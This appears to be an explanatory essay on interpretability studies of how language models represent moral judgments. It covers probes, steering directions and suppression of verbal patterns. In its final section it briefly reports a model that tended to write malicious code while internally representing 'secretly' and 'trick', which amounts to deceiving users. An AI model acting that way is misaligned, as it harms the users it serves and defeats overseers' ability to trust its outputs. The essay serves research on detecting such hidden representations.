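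When the researchers added a direction to a running model, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to how much they added. This happened in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. It is good evidence that the directions can affect what a model says, but because the questionnaire asks about general moral views, the result concerns stated principles more than verdicts on particular cases.

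The researchers also take the separate directions as evidence that morality involves several distinct concerns, not only harm. This seems hasty, since a model may have separate directions for almost any topics. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measured how similar the directions for six moral foundations were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions were therefore unusually similar to each other.

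They might have morality in common, but the study couldn't rule out that they shared only emotional intensity. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones, so a fairer comparison would use equally upsetting sentences about disease or bad luck. The study also used small models and trained each probe on only 32 pairs of sentences, all written by another language model.

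It also isn't clear that these directions represent evaluations. A probe that separates moral sentences from neutral ones detects whether a sentence is about morality, not approval or disapproval. In one of the study's scenarios, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The direction for such dilemmas partly combined the directions for care and authority, and the study's interpretation is that it represents the conflict, not a decision about it. If Maria had only this kind of representation, she would know that Daniel's lie raised a moral question but not whether it was wrong.

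### What a model could say but doesn't

People may have implicit evaluations without expressing them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding representations that are available for a model to express in words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds a pattern of activity that tends, across many texts, to make the model output that word immediately or later. Liga and colleagues used the same method to find their pattern for moral words.

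A model often uses such patterns without outputting the words they represent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appears in its internal activity. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from eight to six.

But the model can also use information without these patterns. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues call processing that doesn't rely on the patterns "automatic".

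Automatic processing would be a natural place to look for implicit evaluations. When the researchers suppressed the strongest of these verbal patterns across a band of layers, the model became very bad at multi-step reasoning but could still classify the sentiment of a text. It may therefore be able to evaluate something without relying much on the patterns it uses for reasoning and report. However, the researchers deliberately did not suppress patterns for words the model was likely to say next, so a pattern for an answer such as "positive" could have remained.

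They didn't separately test moral verdicts, but someone could with the two versions of Daniel's lie. Suppose a model normally condemns the lie at home but excuses it at the party, where Ana can't change her jacket. If it still did so with the verbal patterns suppressed, its moral distinction between the lies would be automatic in this sense. If it condemned both, it would seem to need those patterns to distinguish the two cases.

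Models also have something like unspoken reactions, which arise quickly and without anyone asking for them. Gurnee and colleagues found that, after further training, internal patterns for empathy or concern about safety could appear while a model was still reading a user's message. When they made a model begin a reply that went against its preferences, a pattern for "but" appeared.

The researchers also told models to ignore a topic while copying an unrelated sentence. The topic's pattern appeared less often than when they told models to concentrate on the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention it. So models don't fully control these representations, which makes it more reasonable to call some of them unintended. Still, the method can only find patterns linked to words, so a reaction it detects is more like an unstated judgment than a wordless feeling of distaste.

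The same paper reports evidence that learning to state principles can change what guides a model's behavior, rather than just adding commentary. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior then improved even when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behavior directly. Suppressing the patterns that the training had added, for words such as "honest" and "integrity", undid most of the improvement.

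### Labels and the text behind them

Evidence of a hidden attitude requires two measurements that could disagree, one of what people say and one of how they react. A probe of a model's internal representations isn't an independent second measurement, because researchers train it to reproduce labels people gave. If the probe classified a lie as innocent and the labelers had called the lie wrong, the researchers would count this as an error by the probe, not as a discovery about what the model really thinks.

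Even the methods that don't use labels depend on words. Liga and colleagues identified heads by their effect on words such as "acceptable", and Gurnee and colleagues defined their patterns by what the model might say. This weakens the case for treating inner evaluations as an alternative to verdicts, because the researchers found those evaluations using verdicts or other words.

Labels also don't record why an act is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 cases and choose the moral principles that supported many of their judgments. Three leading models agreed with the majority of people on 88% to 89% of the cases. On everyday moral cases, however, the principles that people and models chose had an average overlap of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical choices. The overlap between people was also low (0.42),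 so the models weren't dramatically different. But a probe trained only on the final labels could fit them equally well whether a model's judgments depended on harm, respect or something else.

Internal representations also differ from implicit attitudes in their origin. Models learn from text that contains people's verdicts, principles and excuses, including principles that people made up to defend verdicts they had already reached. A person's quick reactions depend partly on what other people say, but they can also come from direct experience, such as being lied to. When a person's words and reactions disagree, we might therefore trust the reactions for information that the words leave out. We have less reason to do this with a model, because its representations and verdicts both come largely from the same text.

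The representations can still be useful. People's verdicts follow distinctions that most of them can't state, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A model that learns from enough verdicts might learn those distinctions too, even though few of the texts explain them. Its representations could then be a better guide to its moral concept than the principles in its output. But this advantage would come from capturing the pattern in people's verdicts, so it gives little reason to distrust verdicts.

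### Feelings and characters

Someone who overhears a lie may feel a flash of distaste that they didn't choose and can't easily stop. Nobody has established that language models have anything comparable. Gurnee and colleagues found internal patterns for emotional words such as "panic" when the model's answer didn't mention the emotion. But such a pattern might only represent that a situation is alarming, just as a novelist can describe an alarming situation without being alarmed.

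In another experiment, Claude models' descriptions of their own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical when the researchers suppressed the strongest verbal patterns. Suppressing them had the same effect when a model described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The patterns evidently help a model write about experience, whether its own or someone else's, so they aren't good evidence that it has feelings. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on this research, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

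Language models have no established counterpart to affect, which weakens the comparison between their internal representations and the gut feelings central to Haidt's and Greene's accounts. It weakens the comparison with Mikhail's unconscious rules about cause and intention less, since a model could follow such rules without feeling anything. If a model can use the same mechanism to evaluate mocking a child and losing a raffle without feeling disgust, then disgust need not be the reason people tend to confuse "wrong" with "bad" either.

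A model can also voice many characters, which makes its reactions harder to attribute. When a person reacts badly to a lie, psychologists can usually assume that the reaction is the person's own. But if a pattern for "wrong" appears while a model is writing the scene in *Huckleberry Finn* where Huck decides to help Jim, the pattern might represent what Huck thinks, what Twain's readers will think, or what the model would say if a user asked.

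Some evidence suggests that later training makes it clearer which character a model's internal patterns belong to. Gurnee and colleagues found that after this training, the verbal patterns reflected more of the point of view of the assistant that users talk to. When Claude played another character, the patterns marked its replies as fictional. But Liga and colleagues had their models complete bare sentences outside the usual chat format, so their results don't clearly belong to an assistant or any other character.

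A language model can play many characters, so both its inner evaluations and its stated verdicts may belong to the character it is voicing rather than to the model itself. Researchers could test for this by having a model judge the same act as itself and then as Huck. An internal pattern that changed with the stated verdict would represent the current speaker's opinion, while one that stayed the same despite the change in verdict would more likely be the model's own.

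### Taking a component out

The strongest reason to study inner evaluations in models is that researchers can remove them. Nobody can switch off Maria's distaste for a few seconds to see whether she still condemns Daniel. Psychologists have changed people's scores on implicit measures, but they don't know whether the underlying evaluations changed too. In a model, researchers can suppress a particular internal pattern, leave most others alone and measure the effect on the model's verdict.

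These experiments have their own problems. Liga and colleagues shifted a model's evaluations by 40% to 240% of its original preference by adding a general "acceptable" direction. This shows that the direction is enough to change a judgment, but such a large push may put the model in a state it would never normally reach. Removing a component can also disrupt other things the component does. Both problems make the comparisons with random heads and with other kinds of norm important.

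Researchers can also find things inside a model that its answers don't reveal. In a model that tended to write malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found patterns for "secretly" and "trick". What the model represented differed from what it said, but this doesn't show that it had a hidden *moral* view. A model might represent that it is tricking a user without representing this as either acceptable or wrong. Daniel, too, knew he was lying to Ana but may have thought it was fine. To find a hidden moral view, researchers would need a model that calls an act acceptable while the activity that normally leads it to condemn such acts is still present. They would then have to remove that activity and show that the model became more willing to do the act.
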